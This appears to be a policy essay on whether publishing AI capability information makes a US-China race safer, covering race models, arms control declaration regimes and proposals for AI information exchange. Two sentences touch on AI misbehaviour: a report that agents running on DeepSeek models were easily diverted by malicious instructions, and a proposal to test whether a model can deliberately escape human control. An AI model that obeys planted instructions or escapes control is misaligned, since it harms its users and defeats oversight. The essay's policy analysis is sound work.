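Nobody can observe how the United States and China would have behaved without public AI leaderboards. Researchers have instead used game theory to study whether rivals in a technology race take fewer risks when they know each other's capabilities.

The usual case for transparency is that a state that overestimates its rival will race harder than it needs to. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) gives the example of long-range missiles in the 1950s. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted in October 1957 that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages", hoping the Americans would think themselves too far behind to compete. The US Air Force did believe the Soviet Union was far ahead, but the United States responded by rapidly building its own missiles.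 By the time it learned in 1961 that the Soviet Union had only four, the United States had 40.

The same example shows that accurate information can come too late. The United States had more than 1,000 of these missiles by 1965, so it built most of them after discovering its mistake. Similarly, Albert Einstein said in 1947 that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one. Yet the American bomb programme kept taking unnecessary risks after it was clear that Germany would lose the war.

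### The model in *Racing to the Precipice*

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, challenged the usual case. They modelled several teams racing to build the first powerful AI and found that even accurate information can make the race more dangerous. The model has three main terms:

- Capability, *c*, is how good a team is at building AI. It is a random number between 0 and a maximum, *µ*.
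- Safety effort, *s*, is how many precautions the team takes, from 0 for none to 1 for complete safety.
- Enmity, *e*, is how much a team minds a rival's success, from 0 for not at all to 1 for as much as a disaster.

Precautions slow a team down, so its performance is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest performance wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins and its AI works, 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever caused it.

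Armstrong and his co-authors compared three information conditions. With no information, a team does not know even its own capability. With private information, each team knows only its own. With public information, every team knows every team's capability. Perfectly accurate leaderboards would come closest to the public condition.

### How a lead limits safety

Suppose there are two teams with public information, and the leading team is ahead in capability by Δ and chooses safety *s*. The trailing team can let the leader win, which is worth (1 − *e*)*s* to it, or undercut the leader by taking fewer precautions. To make up for its lower capability, it has to set its own safety just below *s* − Δ, which makes its payoff just below *s* − Δ too.

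Undercutting pays if

*s* − Δ > (1 − *e*)*s*, which simplifies to *s* > Δ/*e*.

The leader's highest stable safety level is therefore its lead divided by enmity, capped at 1. This matches Armstrong and colleagues' formula.

If enmity is 0.8, a lead of 0.4 lets the leader sustain a safety level of 0.5. The trailing team's expected payoff is then 0.1 whether it undercuts the leader's safety level (0.5 − 0.4) or lets the leader win (0.2 × 0.5). If the leader tried a safety level of 0.7, the trailing team could win with a level just under 0.3, for a higher expected payoff than the 0.14 from letting the leader win. A lead of only 0.1 sustains a safety level of 0.125, which means an 87.5 per cent chance of disaster.

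Dario Amodei makes the same kind of argument when he says that the American lead over China limits how far American companies can slow down. But in the formula, safety also depends on enmity. If enmity fell from 0.8 to 0.4, a lead of 0.4 would be enough for complete safety, so a government can make a race safer by improving relations as well as by getting further ahead.

### When public information is worse

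The table gives the average chance of disaster, calculated from the paper's formulas, for two teams with an enmity of 0.8. The maximum capability, *µ*, determines how much natural ability matters compared with cutting corners.

| Maximum capability | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38% | 63% | 59% |
| 2 | 0% | 27% | 35% |

In both rows, risk is lowest when teams know nothing about their chances, because they then gain less from cutting corners. This finding has little practical use, since developers in 2026 know a good deal about their own models and no policy could remove that knowledge.

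Comparing private with public information is more useful, and the result of that comparison depends on *µ*. According to the paper's abstract, danger increases the more teams know about each other, but the paper's analysis includes exceptions, as the first row of the table shows.

Two pairs of teams from the second row show why knowing a rival's capability can either raise or reduce risk. With private information, each team's safety level is its capability divided by 1.8. If the teams' capabilities are 1.5 and 1.4, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.83 when it doesn't know that its rival is close, but only 0.125 when it does. If the capabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, the leader chooses 0.5 under private information because it fears that its rival may be stronger. When it can see how far ahead it is, it chooses complete safety.

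A published score can therefore reassure a leader with a large lead and alarm one with a small lead. A lag of about six months between American and Chinese models could be either large or small in this sense, because nobody knows how to convert months into Δ.

### How much a small advantage matters

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the team with the higher performance always wins, however small its advantage. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager added luck. In their version, the first of two states wins with probability

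P(first state wins) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*m*(*k*₁ − *k*₂)))

where *k*₁ and *k*₂ are the two states' performances and *m* is the decisiveness of the race. The formula has the same shape as the one behind Arena's ratings. If a state is ahead by 0.2, it wins 60 per cent of the time when *m* is 2 and 88 per cent of the time when *m* is 10. As *m* grows without limit, the model turns into the earlier one.

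The other assumptions are much the same. Two states have random capabilities, each trades safety against performance, and a disaster harms both equally. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that public information is safer than private information unless the race is highly decisive. In their main example, with a maximum capability of 1.44 and an enmity of 0.9, public information becomes more dangerous than private information when decisiveness exceeds 6. Above that level, two states that know they are close cut safety sharply, because a small gain in performance greatly improves their chances. Below it, cutting safety improves their chances too little to justify the danger, and public information still has its main benefit, which is that a weak state can see it is behind and stop taking risks to catch up.

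The added risk from public information in that example doesn't keep growing. In the limiting case where the better performer always wins, the earlier paper's formulas give a 49 per cent chance of disaster under both conditions. The case against publishing capabilities is therefore narrower than the phrase "information hazard", which both papers use, might suggest.

Decisiveness can change during a race. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in rival countries were still publishing important results on nuclear fission. By 1942 the American and British governments had a much clearer idea of what to build. The United States then increased its spending sharply and went ahead with the first test, although the physicist Edward Teller still worried that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere.

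AI is hard to place on this scale. The best score on Epoch AI's index has risen fairly steadily since 2024, which suggests that more resources produce predictable progress and that decisiveness is high. But American companies have often overtaken each other within months, so a small lead has rarely been decisive. Neither paper estimates *m* for AI.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also tested their argument against history. Their example of public information between close rivals is the launch of Sputnik, the first satellite, in October 1957. President Eisenhower had given the American satellite programme a low priority, but Sputnik made it urgent, and the United States launched its own satellite four months later. South Africa, by contrast, built six nuclear weapons in secret between 1979 and 1990 without starting a race. These cases make the mechanism plausible, but the researchers chose only one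 for each combination of gap and information, so they can't show how often it works.

### One winner and one kind of capability

Both models assume a single race with a single winner. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report from the American research organisation RAND, notes that states, companies and researchers are in several overlapping races. It also criticises Armstrong and colleagues for leaving out the incentives behind decisions to invest. But in its own model, exactly one country builds artificial general intelligence, and both countries have the same information.

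So far, the AI race has looked more like a series of releases, in which the loser of one round competes again a few months later. If winning a round brings only a modest advantage, a rival's success does the other side little harm. In the models, this is low enmity, and each side can be careful without risking much. A government that expects one breakthrough to decide everything will act as if enmity were high. Treasury Secretary Bessent's warning that "nothing else would matter" if China won is an extreme version of that belief.

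The losing side can also cause a disaster if both countries deploy dangerous systems. When Emery-Xu and colleagues allowed for this, risk rose under all three information conditions. In the earlier example with a lead of 0.4, the leader's safety level is 0.5 and the trailing team's is 0.1. If both counted equally, overall safety would be 0.3 even before either side changed its behaviour. Each side would also have less reason to be careful, because its precautions would cover only part of the danger.

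The number of competitors also matters, since each country has several leading developers. With five teams, an enmity of 0.8 and a maximum capability of 2, the formulas in *Racing to the Precipice* give about a 60 per cent chance of disaster under both private and public information. Public information therefore adds almost no risk, unlike in the two-team race, but the race is much more dangerous overall. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, similarly found that splitting a fixed pool of resources among more companies shifts resources from safety to speed.

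The second assumption is that capability is one number. But a country can be closer to the frontier in hacking than in general ability, as CAISI found for GLM-5.2, so its rival may have a large lead in one field and almost none in another.

Benchmark scores also differ from capability as defined in the models. A benchmark tests a finished product, whose quality depends partly on how much time and computing power the developer devoted to safety instead. A score is therefore closer to performance, *c* − *s*. A team with capability 0.8 and safety 0.3 has the same performance as one with capability 0.6 and safety 0.1. A leaderboard would show them tied, although the first team is both more capable and more careful.

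### Noisy and unequal information

Public information in these models is perfect, so everyone knows the exact gap and knows that everyone else knows it. Real leaderboards have margins of error and contradict each other, as the conflicting estimates of autumn 2026 showed. Armstrong and colleagues mention in a footnote that capability information could be "uncertain and fuzzy", but they do not model this uncertainty.

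Their formula can still show the effect of misjudging the lead. Suppose enmity is 0.8 and the true lead is 0.4, but the leader trusts a ranking that puts it at 0.1. The leader will cut its safety level from 0.5 to 0.125, though it would have won at 0.5, and the chance of disaster will rise from 50 to 87.5 per cent.

If the leader overestimates its lead, it can lose the race, but the risk of disaster can also fall. Suppose the true lead is 0.1 but the leader believes it is 0.4. It will choose a safety level of 0.5, and a trailing team that knows the truth and expects the mistake can win with a safety level just under 0.4. The chance of disaster is then about 60 per cent, compared with 87.5 per cent if the leader had also known the truth.

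Errors in leaderboards can thus raise or lower the risk, depending on who believes them and whether they overstate or understate a rival's capability. Governments that plan for the worst are more likely to overestimate a rival. An American official who sees a 3 per cent gap on one site and an eight-month Chinese lag in a government report may prepare for the 3 per cent gap, which suggests a smaller lead, because being caught unprepared seems worse than spending too much.

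The two countries also have unequal information, because American testers can download many of the best Chinese models, while the leading American models are closed. Developers in both countries have unreleased models too. In practice, then, each country's capability is partly private and partly public information, and China's is more public than America's.

Both models also treat what rivals know about each other's capability as fixed, but states can choose what to reveal. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that racing is likely to promote secrecy. If so, the public record may shrink just as the race becomes more decisive. In these models, that loss of information could make the race safer or more dangerous, depending on how close the rivals are.

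### An experiment with visible progress

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people behave when they can see a rival's progress. It paired 338 participants, recruited online, as competing companies. In each round, a player chose either safe development, which moved their company forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved it forward one and a half steps and paid more immediately. Each race lasted at least five rounds, and every round after that had a 20 per cent chance of being the last.

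Unsafe choices raised a player's risk of a setback that would wipe out their earnings if they won or tied. The maximum risk was 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. The researchers had predicted that players facing a maximum of 90 per cent would be more careful than those facing 60, but found no significant difference. Players' general attitude to risk did not predict their choices either.

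The rival's most recent choice was a better predictor. Among players who were tied with their opponent and had just played safe, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just made one. Players who were behind also tended to choose unsafe development more often than those who were ahead, but this evidence is weaker. The difference was statistically significant in only one of the two main analyses, and the estimate was in the opposite direction for players who had just made an unsafe choice.

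If the finding about trailing players holds up, it counts against the reassuring part of the theory, in which a team gives up racing when it sees it is far behind. But in the theory a disaster harms everyone, while in the experiment a setback hurt only the player who suffered it, and only if that player won or tied. A player who was losing therefore had little to fear from taking risks.

The researchers found these patterns after their original predictions had failed, so the patterns need confirmation. The experiment also can't show whether transparency makes races safer, because every player saw the same information. A direct test would hide the rival's progress from half the pairs.

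### Information for an agreement

These race models leave out one of the main uses of information, helping rivals reach an agreement. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a deal in which the leader shares some of its discoveries and the trailing state agrees not to pursue one kind of technology. When the rewards of winning are high, whether this deal can prevent a race depends on the size of the gap between the two states. Knowing the gap could help them judge whether such a deal is possible.

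An agreement to limit a technology also requires each side to check that the other is complying. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that most attempts fail at this step. Monitoring has to reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the other side would rather exploit the information than keep the agreement. They call this the transparency–security trade-off.

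Their first condition can be written as an inequality. If secret arming costs next to nothing, a state will keep an agreement only if

[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)] × *S* ≥ *λ* × *G*

where *λ* is the chance that secret arming succeeds in a given period, *τ* is the chance that monitors detect it if it has not yet succeeded, *S* is the value the agreement creates and *G* is the gain from having the new weapon. If *λ* is 10 per cent and the weapon is worth twice as much as the agreement, monitors need an 11 per cent chance of detecting an attempt. If it is worth five times as much, they need 44 per cent. The more decisive a technology is, the closer the monitoring has to be.

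Close monitoring can be dangerous for the state that accepts it. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors looking for banned weapons in Iraq needed access to Saddam Hussein's palaces and to the office that hid his weapons programmes. That office also handled his personal security, and the United States was trying to overthrow him. Iraq obstructed the inspections even though it had suspended its programmes by 1996. Coe and Vaynman argue that the danger depends on which other secrets are "colocated" with what inspectors need to see.

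By that standard, a benchmark score is fairly safe to share, because it does not reveal where a data centre is or how to attack it. It resembles a sensor that American negotiators devised for the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. The sensor could detect whether a missile leaving a factory was of the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

More detailed test results carry more risk. CAISI found that agents running on DeepSeek's models were easy to divert with malicious instructions, which is useful to a customer but also to someone planning an attack. Open weights reveal much more, because they give a rival the model itself. Testing an unreleased closed model could require access to a company's servers, where its weights and training methods may also be stored.

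Even a score alone could make a country a target if it suggested the country was about to gain a decisive advantage. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite a model by Bas and Coe in which a rival's estimated time to finish a weapon predicts preventive war better than the existence of its weapons programme. A six-month gap between AI models that both countries keep replacing is a much weaker reason to attack than a weapon nearing completion.

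Transparency is the harder condition for scores to meet. Between the world wars, the great powers could limit large warships without inspections because a battleship took years to build and spies or newspapers would notice it. But a developer can train an AI model that never appears on a leaderboard. Good public scores could help two governments judge how close they are in capability, but not whether either has kept a promise not to build something.

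## Arms control cases where open sources and declarations coexist

Governments have sometimes declared facts about their weapons that independent researchers were already piecing together from public sources. Comparing the two records shows what the declarations added.

| Subject | Official record | Duty to report | Means of checking it |
|---|---|---|---|
| International arms sales | UN Register of Conventional Arms | Voluntary | Buyer and seller both report, and researchers keep their own database |
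| American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons | Data exchanges under the New START treaty | Legal obligation until 2026 | Inspections, satellites and researchers' estimates |
| Biological research | Annual returns under the Biological Weapons Convention | Political commitment | No inspections and few independent studies |

### Arms sales in the UN Register and SIPRI's database

The UN General Assembly set up the Register of Conventional Arms in December 1991, after Iraq's invasion of Kuwait. Every year the UN asks its members to report their imports and exports of seven kinds of major weapon. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) has tracked the arms trade since the 1960s from public sources such as news reports and official statements. SIPRI puts uncertain figures in brackets.

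*Arms Watch* (Laurance, Wezeman and Wulf 1993), which SIPRI published, compared the Register's first returns with SIPRI's own entries. The table gives the number of weapons each source recorded for 1992.

| Type of weapon | UN Register | SIPRI |
|---|---|---|
| Tanks | 1,733 | 1,964 |
| Armoured combat vehicles | 1,625 | 618 |
| Large artillery | 1,676 | 564 |
| Combat aircraft | 270 | 447 |
| Attack helicopters | 40 | 63 |
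| Warships | 33 | 14 |
| Missiles and launchers | 67,838 | 1,590 |

The Register added the most information on artillery and armoured vehicles, which SIPRI found hard to track. China disclosed delivering 106 artillery pieces to Iran, and Bulgaria disclosed delivering 210 to Syria. Neither sale had appeared in any public record before. Even France, whose exports journalists followed more closely, disclosed 175 guns for Saudi Arabia that SIPRI had missed.

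SIPRI did better on aircraft. It recorded transfers of Swiss trainer aircraft to Thailand and Brazilian ones to Colombia, which none of the four governments reported. Air forces can arm such aircraft, but the Register's definitions let governments decide whether to count them. Definitions also explain most of the huge difference in missiles. Brazil reported 50,328 unguided rockets for Saudi Arabia, nearly three-quarters of the Register's total, and SIPRI does not count such rockets.

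Official returns also corrected SIPRI's dates. SIPRI had estimated that 50 of the 150 armoured personnel carriers Greece ordered from the United States arrived in 1992, but both governments reported that all 150 arrived that year. SIPRI had also recorded the delivery of 36 Skyhawk aircraft to Argentina too early.

Governments also often disagreed with each other. Only 51 of the Register's 192 entries matched a report from the other party to the sale, mainly because the other party had not reported it. Some mismatches arose because governments differed on when a delivery takes place. Germany reported exporting a submarine to South Korea in 1992 because the two sides had signed the papers, but the South Korean navy did not commission it until January 1993. Laurance and colleagues found no sign that any government was cheating.

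The mismatches persisted in 2017. Wezeman (2019), in *Reporting to the United Nations Register of Conventional Arms for 2017*, found that only 20 of the 81 reported exports to countries that had also sent in a return matched the importer's account. Russia left out the combat aircraft and attack helicopters it delivered to Egypt that year, although its own president's office had announced them, so the Russian press was more informative about these deliveries than Russia's declaration.

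Missiles are the most sensitive category, probably because stocks of ammunition reveal how well a country could fight. China reported sending missiles or launchers to Pakistan but entered the number as "Not declared". Australia did the same for its imports from the United States, but the United States reported the number as four. One government's declaration can therefore reveal what its trading partner withheld, if that government is more open.

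The official record still added facts that no outsider had. France's return for 2017 reported exports of more than 600 armoured vehicles to nine countries, many under contracts that researchers knew about only in outline. Wezeman also credits the Register with much new information on China and Russia, which publish little else about their arms sales. Their returns give little detail, though. *The Case for Strengthening Transparency in Conventional Arms Transfers* (Holtom, Mensah and Nicolin, 2022) notes that Russia reported 12 combat aircraft for Vietnam in 2021 without saying which type, which a neighbour would need to know to judge the threat.

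### Who reports, and whether a legal duty helps

The number of governments reporting rose from 78 in the first year to a peak of 124 in 2001, then fell to 48 for 2017. By the end of August 2022, only 40 governments, or 21 per cent of UN members, had reported for 2021, according to UNIDIR's *The end of transparency in international arms transfers?* (2022).

That decline exaggerates the loss of information, because many of the missing returns would have been "nil returns", filed by countries that had bought and sold nothing. Holtom and colleagues put the share of nil returns at 59 per cent in 2000–2003 and 10 per cent for 2020. If those shares also held for the 124 returns of 2001 and the 40 for 2021, the number of states reporting any trade fell only from about 51 to 36. The largest exporters have mostly kept reporting, so the Register still captures around 90 per cent of the world's arms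 trade by volume, according to an estimate by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office.

Importers report less often than exporters. Only three of the ten largest importers reported for 2017, compared with nine of the ten largest exporters. Participation was especially low in Africa and the Middle East, where tensions gave neighbours more reason to want the information. However, states may fail to report for reasons other than secrecy. Wezeman, George and Wezeman (2024), in *Transparency in Armaments in South East Asia*, found that officials in the region struggled with short deadlines, staff turnover and a lack of training, yet gave detailed answers when they did report.

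The Register has a larger gap in its coverage of weapons that countries make for themselves. The UN invites governments to report these weapons, but only four did so for 2021. The Register therefore contains little information about the arsenals of the United States and China, which build most of their own weapons. SIPRI fills part of this gap by recording weapons that one country makes under licence from another.

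The Arms Trade Treaty requires its parties to report almost the same data that the Register requests, so comparing the two helps test whether a legal duty would increase reporting. Of the 89 governments that owed a treaty report for 2017, 54 (61 per cent) had sent one by March 2019, while only 36 (about 40 per cent) had reported to the Register. These governments were thus about one and a half times as likely to report when they had to, although the treaty's coverage of small arms may also have made it more relevant to some of them.

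The effect has weakened with time. Stohl and Bramlett (2025), in *Ten Years of ATT Reporting*, found that governments had submitted 87 per cent of the reports due for 2015 but 69 per cent of those for 2023. The number of governments keeping their reports from the public also rose, from two of 54 in the first year to 22 of 72 for 2024. China belongs to the treaty and reported on time for 2024, but the United States is not a party.

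SIPRI's database draws partly on official documents, and Fleurant describes shrinking government reporting as a problem for the researchers who compile its figures. The database and government declarations are therefore less independent than they look, and outsiders cannot fully replace a declaration that governments stop making.

Declarations can also help hold a government to account. Ukraine reported delivering tanks and artillery to Kenya in 2007. The following year pirates seized a ship carrying more Ukrainian weapons on the same route, and journalists and arms specialists established that at least some of the weapons had gone on to South Sudan. The pirates and journalists exposed the affair, but Ukraine had already officially named Kenya as the buyer. Other governments could therefore raise the matter with Kenya in private, and the public could question Kenya's account.

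There is little evidence that the Register has prevented dangerous build-ups of weapons, which was its founders' main aim. A successful warning might leave no trace, but most large importers do not file returns, so it is hard to see how their neighbours could have relied on the Register.

### What New START revealed about nuclear forces

The United States and Russia accepted much closer scrutiny under New START, which they signed in 2010. The treaty limited each side to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and allowed 18 inspections a year, according to the Arms Control Association. The two governments exchanged data twice a year and notified each other of changes in between, such as a missile leaving its base. By early 2023, they had sent more than 25,000 of these notifications.

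Inspectors could count the warheads on a missile, which no satellite can do. At a missile base, the host country declared the number on each missile, and the inspectors chose one missile to examine. The hosts then opened the front of it, with covers over the warheads to hide their design, and the inspectors counted them.

Researchers at the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a non-profit group in Washington, make their own estimates from satellite images, official documents and the declared totals. In early 2022 they estimated that Russia had about 1,588 deployed long-range warheads, with roughly 812 on land-based missiles, 576 on submarines and 200 at bomber bases. Russia declared 1,474 on 1 March that year.

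Most of that difference comes from how the treaty counted bombers. It assigned one warhead to each deployed bomber, however many it could carry, while FAS estimated the weapons stored at the bases. Russia had roughly 50 deployed bombers, so counting 50 warheads for them instead of 200 would lower the FAS estimate to 1,438, which is 2 to 3 per cent below the declared figure. The two figures are impressively close, but the researchers had been able to adjust their estimates to the declared totals for 11 years.

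The bomber rule also distorted the American figure. FAS's *Amidst Nuclear Saber Rattling, New START Treaty Demonstrates Importance* describes 45 bomber weapons in the American total as "fake", since the bombers did not normally carry nuclear weapons. The treaty also did not count hundreds of real bomber weapons that were in storage. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that, in an early exchange, the United States had to include 58 Peacekeeper missiles it had already retired. A declared number can therefore be accurate under the treaty's rules and still be a poor measure of military strength.

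Declarations were better than estimates at showing short-term changes. The declared American total rose from 1,389 warheads in September 2021 to 1,515 in March 2022. To work out where the extra 126 had probably gone, FAS assumed that the numbers of land-based missiles and bombers had stayed the same. That left about 1,068 warheads on submarines, 123 more than before. FAS could explain the increase only because the American government had disclosed it, since submarines look the same from above however many warheads their missiles carry.

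The exchanges gave both governments an agreed set of facts. In September 2022 the Russian foreign ministry published the totals for both countries, and the figures TASS reported for American warheads and deployed missiles and bombers matched Washington's. Relations had collapsed over the war in Ukraine by then, but neither side publicly disputed the other's warhead count.

The United States and Russia disputed what belonged in the count. The United States had converted 56 submarine missile launchers and 41 B-52H bombers so that they no longer counted toward the limit, and Russia objected that it could not confirm the conversions. The American total was 800 launchers and bombers, the treaty's maximum, but would have been 897 with the converted ones included. Russia raised the complaint repeatedly without getting a solution it accepted. Still, the treaty gave Russia a commission where it could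 question the conversions, and the United States had to answer with details of specific weapons.

The public saw much less than the governments did. FAS's *New START Aggregate Numbers Released* criticised the first published totals as less detailed than those available under the earlier START treaty, but welcomed as an improvement that the new figures counted the warheads actually on missiles. The Bureau of Arms Control, Verification and Compliance's *New START Treaty Aggregate Numbers of Strategic Offensive Arms* (2011), the American fact sheet for that September, gave only three totals for each country's forces.

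### What disappeared when the exchanges stopped

New START inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In February 2023 Russia suspended its participation in the treaty, and for 1 March the United States published its own count of 1,419 warheads but no Russian figures. The United States then stopped sending Russia its data and notifications. The treaty expired in February 2026. Its text allowed only one extension, which the two governments had already used in 2021.

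Russia had said in 2023 that it would keep to the limits anyway. In its last declaration, for September 2022, it reported 1,549 warheads, one below the maximum of 1,550. The FAS estimate from earlier that year differed from the declared figure by about 36 warheads after the correction for bombers. An error of that size hardly affects a judgement about the balance of power, but it makes the estimate far too imprecise to show whether Russia was within the limit.

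Estimates of nuclear arsenals continued without New START. SIPRI put the world's total at 12,187 warheads in January 2026, according to Gujarat Samachar's *Global nuclear arsenal modernisation accelerates as arms control weakens* (2026). That figure covers all nine nuclear-armed countries and includes warheads the treaty never counted, such as retired and short-range ones. But estimating how many warheads Russia has on its missiles will become harder as the last declaration gets older. That number rose by 75 between March and September 2022 alone.

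Open sources have been most useful where no declaration exists. In 2021, American researchers used commercial satellite images to find more than 200 unannounced missile silos under construction in the deserts of western China. The discovery changed estimates of China's nuclear plans within weeks. However, the images could not show how many silos would hold missiles or how many warheads each missile would carry, and China had no obligation to answer questions about the silos.

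### Biological returns and the Soviet deception

The Biological Weapons Convention bans an entire class of weapon but provides no inspectors. Instead, its members agreed in 1986 to exchange information every year on matters such as high-security laboratories and unusual outbreaks of disease. They later added biodefence programmes, vaccine factories and past work on weapons.

Participation in the Biological Weapons Convention's (BWC) confidence-building measures (CBMs) is rising, unlike in the UN Register. CBW Events (2025), which follows the convention's meetings, counts 106 returns in 2023 and 113 in 2024, from about 60 per cent of the members. Each government decides whether to make its return public, and the BWC Implementation Support Unit's *CBM Report Submissions* links only to returns whose governments have agreed.

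In *BWC confidence-building measures*, Shearer, Potter and colleagues consider the returns a promising tool but question whether they are complete and accurate. They also note that few people analyse the returns and that access is restricted. Part of the difficulty is that researchers have no biological equivalent of SIPRI's database. A satellite can show a laboratory but not whether the scientists inside are making a vaccine or a weapon, since both can require the same equipment.

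Asking for more detail might not help. CBW Events reports that delegates at a meeting in August 2025 discussed improving the forms but worried that longer ones would reduce the number of returns. Some preferred to spend the effort on verification.

The Soviet Union ratified the Biological Weapons Convention in 1975 while secretly expanding a weapons programme that came to employ tens of thousands of people, many of them in an ostensibly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. When the convention's annual exchange of declarations began in 1987, the Soviet Union took part but did not disclose the programme.

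In April 1979, anthrax from a military facility in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk killed more than 60 people. American intelligence suspected a leak, but Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. When they presented that account in the United States in 1988, several American scientists found it plausible. An American team could not visit the city until the 1990s, after the Soviet Union had collapsed. The team mapped where the victims had been and found that most had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the facility.

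Western governments learned the scale of the programme from Vladimir Pasechnik, who had run a Biopreparat institute and defected to Britain in 1989. American and British officials then pressed Moscow for access and visited several sites in 1991. In its 1992 declaration, Russia acknowledged that an offensive programme had existed from 1946 until March 1992, though Western governments doubted that the account was complete.

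The Soviet government had put a false statement on record in its earlier returns, but this did not deter it from continuing the programme, because nobody could check the returns against the laboratories. The returns may even have done harm by giving honest governments unwarranted confidence. A witness eventually exposed the programme, rather than a comparison of the returns with open sources. Under New START, a false warhead count carried a real risk of exposure at the next inspection. Declarations were therefore worth most when someone could check a sample of them.

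### Where AI differs from weapons

Inspectors can count warheads, and a tank that one country exports has to arrive in another. AI capability has no such unit, because a developer can copy a model thousands of times and the model's score changes with the test setup. Governments could not agree on when Germany had delivered a submarine, and they would find it even harder to agree on when a model is finished if its developer keeps training it.

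These cases also differ from AI in ownership. Governments own their nuclear weapons and generally license arms exports, so their ministries already hold the records they declare. The leading AI models belong mostly to companies, so a government would have to get the facts from those companies before declaring them. Biology is the closest of the three cases to AI because its declarations also cover laboratories and factories that the state may not own. It is also the case where a false declaration lasted for years.

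## What a formal declaration regime would add

Proposals for the United States and China to exchange information about AI range from comparing test methods to filing annual reports on the most powerful systems. Few would have either government reveal how capable an unreleased model is, although public sources are weakest on that subject.

### What the proposals would have governments disclose

Shoker and colleagues collected ideas at a 2023 workshop of AI developers, academics and policy researchers. The least revealing idea was for a government to name the officials who must approve a potentially worrying AI system, or define which capabilities need their approval. A government could also describe how it tests systems before using them. System cards would reveal more, but not the research details a rival would need to copy a model.

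The workshop also discussed pooling accident reports, using anonymous data or a trusted third party to protect companies' secrets. Participants did not settle what would count as an incident or why a state would report one. Most of these measures would be voluntary. Shoker and colleagues consider this an advantage, since a government that refuses to sign a treaty may still try something it can easily drop. A rival that had come to rely on the information would see the ease of withdrawal as a drawback.

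The most detailed timetable comes from Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that wants to halt the development of AI much smarter than people. Their draft treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, about a tenth of what DeepSeek needed for V4-Pro. An appendix describes how the United States and China might get there in stages. In the second stage, each government would confidentially tell the other every year about its "high-consequence" AI systems:

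- the purpose and capabilities of each system
- the hardware that runs it
- the locations and capacities of the data centres.

Neither the United States nor China would have to hand over a model's weights or algorithms, but both would give notice before training or deploying models above an agreed size. Limits on training and ways to check them would follow in the third stage. Scher and colleagues call this sequence hypothetical and acknowledge that the political will for their treaty does not yet exist.

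The appendix leaves the size threshold open, and any fixed threshold would soon be too high. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that the computing power needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. If the threshold were 10^25 operations, then a year later a developer could match a model trained at that threshold with between 1.7 × 10^23 and 3.3 × 10^24 operations, without having to declare it.

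Barnett, who also works at MIRI, proposes that governments share data-centre locations and updates on their internal AI capabilities with each other. Of these 2026 proposals, his comes closest to an exchange of test results. Brookings suggests exchanging testing protocols for a short list of dangers, such as hacking, help with biological weapons and defective code that could damage critical infrastructure. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), another American think tank, would add tests of whether a model can deliberately escape human control. It warns that learning to test for a capability can be close to learning to build it.

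The exchange that Treasury Secretary Bessent expected in November was also about methods, so a government could take part without disclosing any scores. Kyle Chan of Brookings considered an AI arms control treaty very unlikely for the foreseeable future, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

### The value of each item

The table compares what the public knows in late 2026 with what a regular exchange between the two governments could add.

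| Item | Public now | What a declaration would add | What would remain unproved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores of released models | Developers' reports, rankings, indices and government tests | An agreed test setup | Whether the developer trained the model for the test |
| Scores of unreleased models | Occasional announcements and leaks | Figures before release, or for models that never come out | Whether the country has a better model |
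| Results with safeguards removed | An average for unnamed American models, and outside tests of open-weight ones | Results for each named model | Whether the testers got the most out of the model |
| A government's formal endorsement | American test reports, but no figures that both governments accept | An official who answers for the figures | Whether the figures are correct |
| Continued reporting if companies stop publishing | Whatever companies choose to release | A schedule, and notice before it ends | Whether companies would give their government the data |
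| A right to ask questions | Anyone can ask, but nobody has to answer | A deadline for a reply | Whether the reply is true |

For released models, the main benefit would be an agreed test setup. DeepSeek reported a score for V4-Pro on SWE-bench Verified that was at least six points higher than the one CAISI measured. If the two governments agreed on the tools and token limits beforehand, they would at least know that the setup had not caused such a difference.

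A declaration regime would add the most information about unreleased models, but declarations about these models would also be the hardest to verify. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) identifies three difficulties when one country evaluates another's model: confirming that the testers have the right model, protecting both sides' secrets, and ensuring that the test measures what it is supposed to.

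A trusted execution environment, a protected area of a chip, could help with the first two, though it would not improve a poor test. The developer would load its model there, and the chip would run only code that both governments had approved. The testers would see the scores but not the weights, and the developer would not see the questions. Comparing the model's files with those the developer uses in its own service would then show whether it had submitted the same model. However, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* cautions that current chips may not withstand an attack by a well-resourced state.

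They also would not reveal an undeclared second model. Barnett points out that a state that keeps inspectors out of its military data centres may also keep them out of classified research programmes. A country's statement that it has no better model may therefore be the most valuable entry on the form and the hardest to check.

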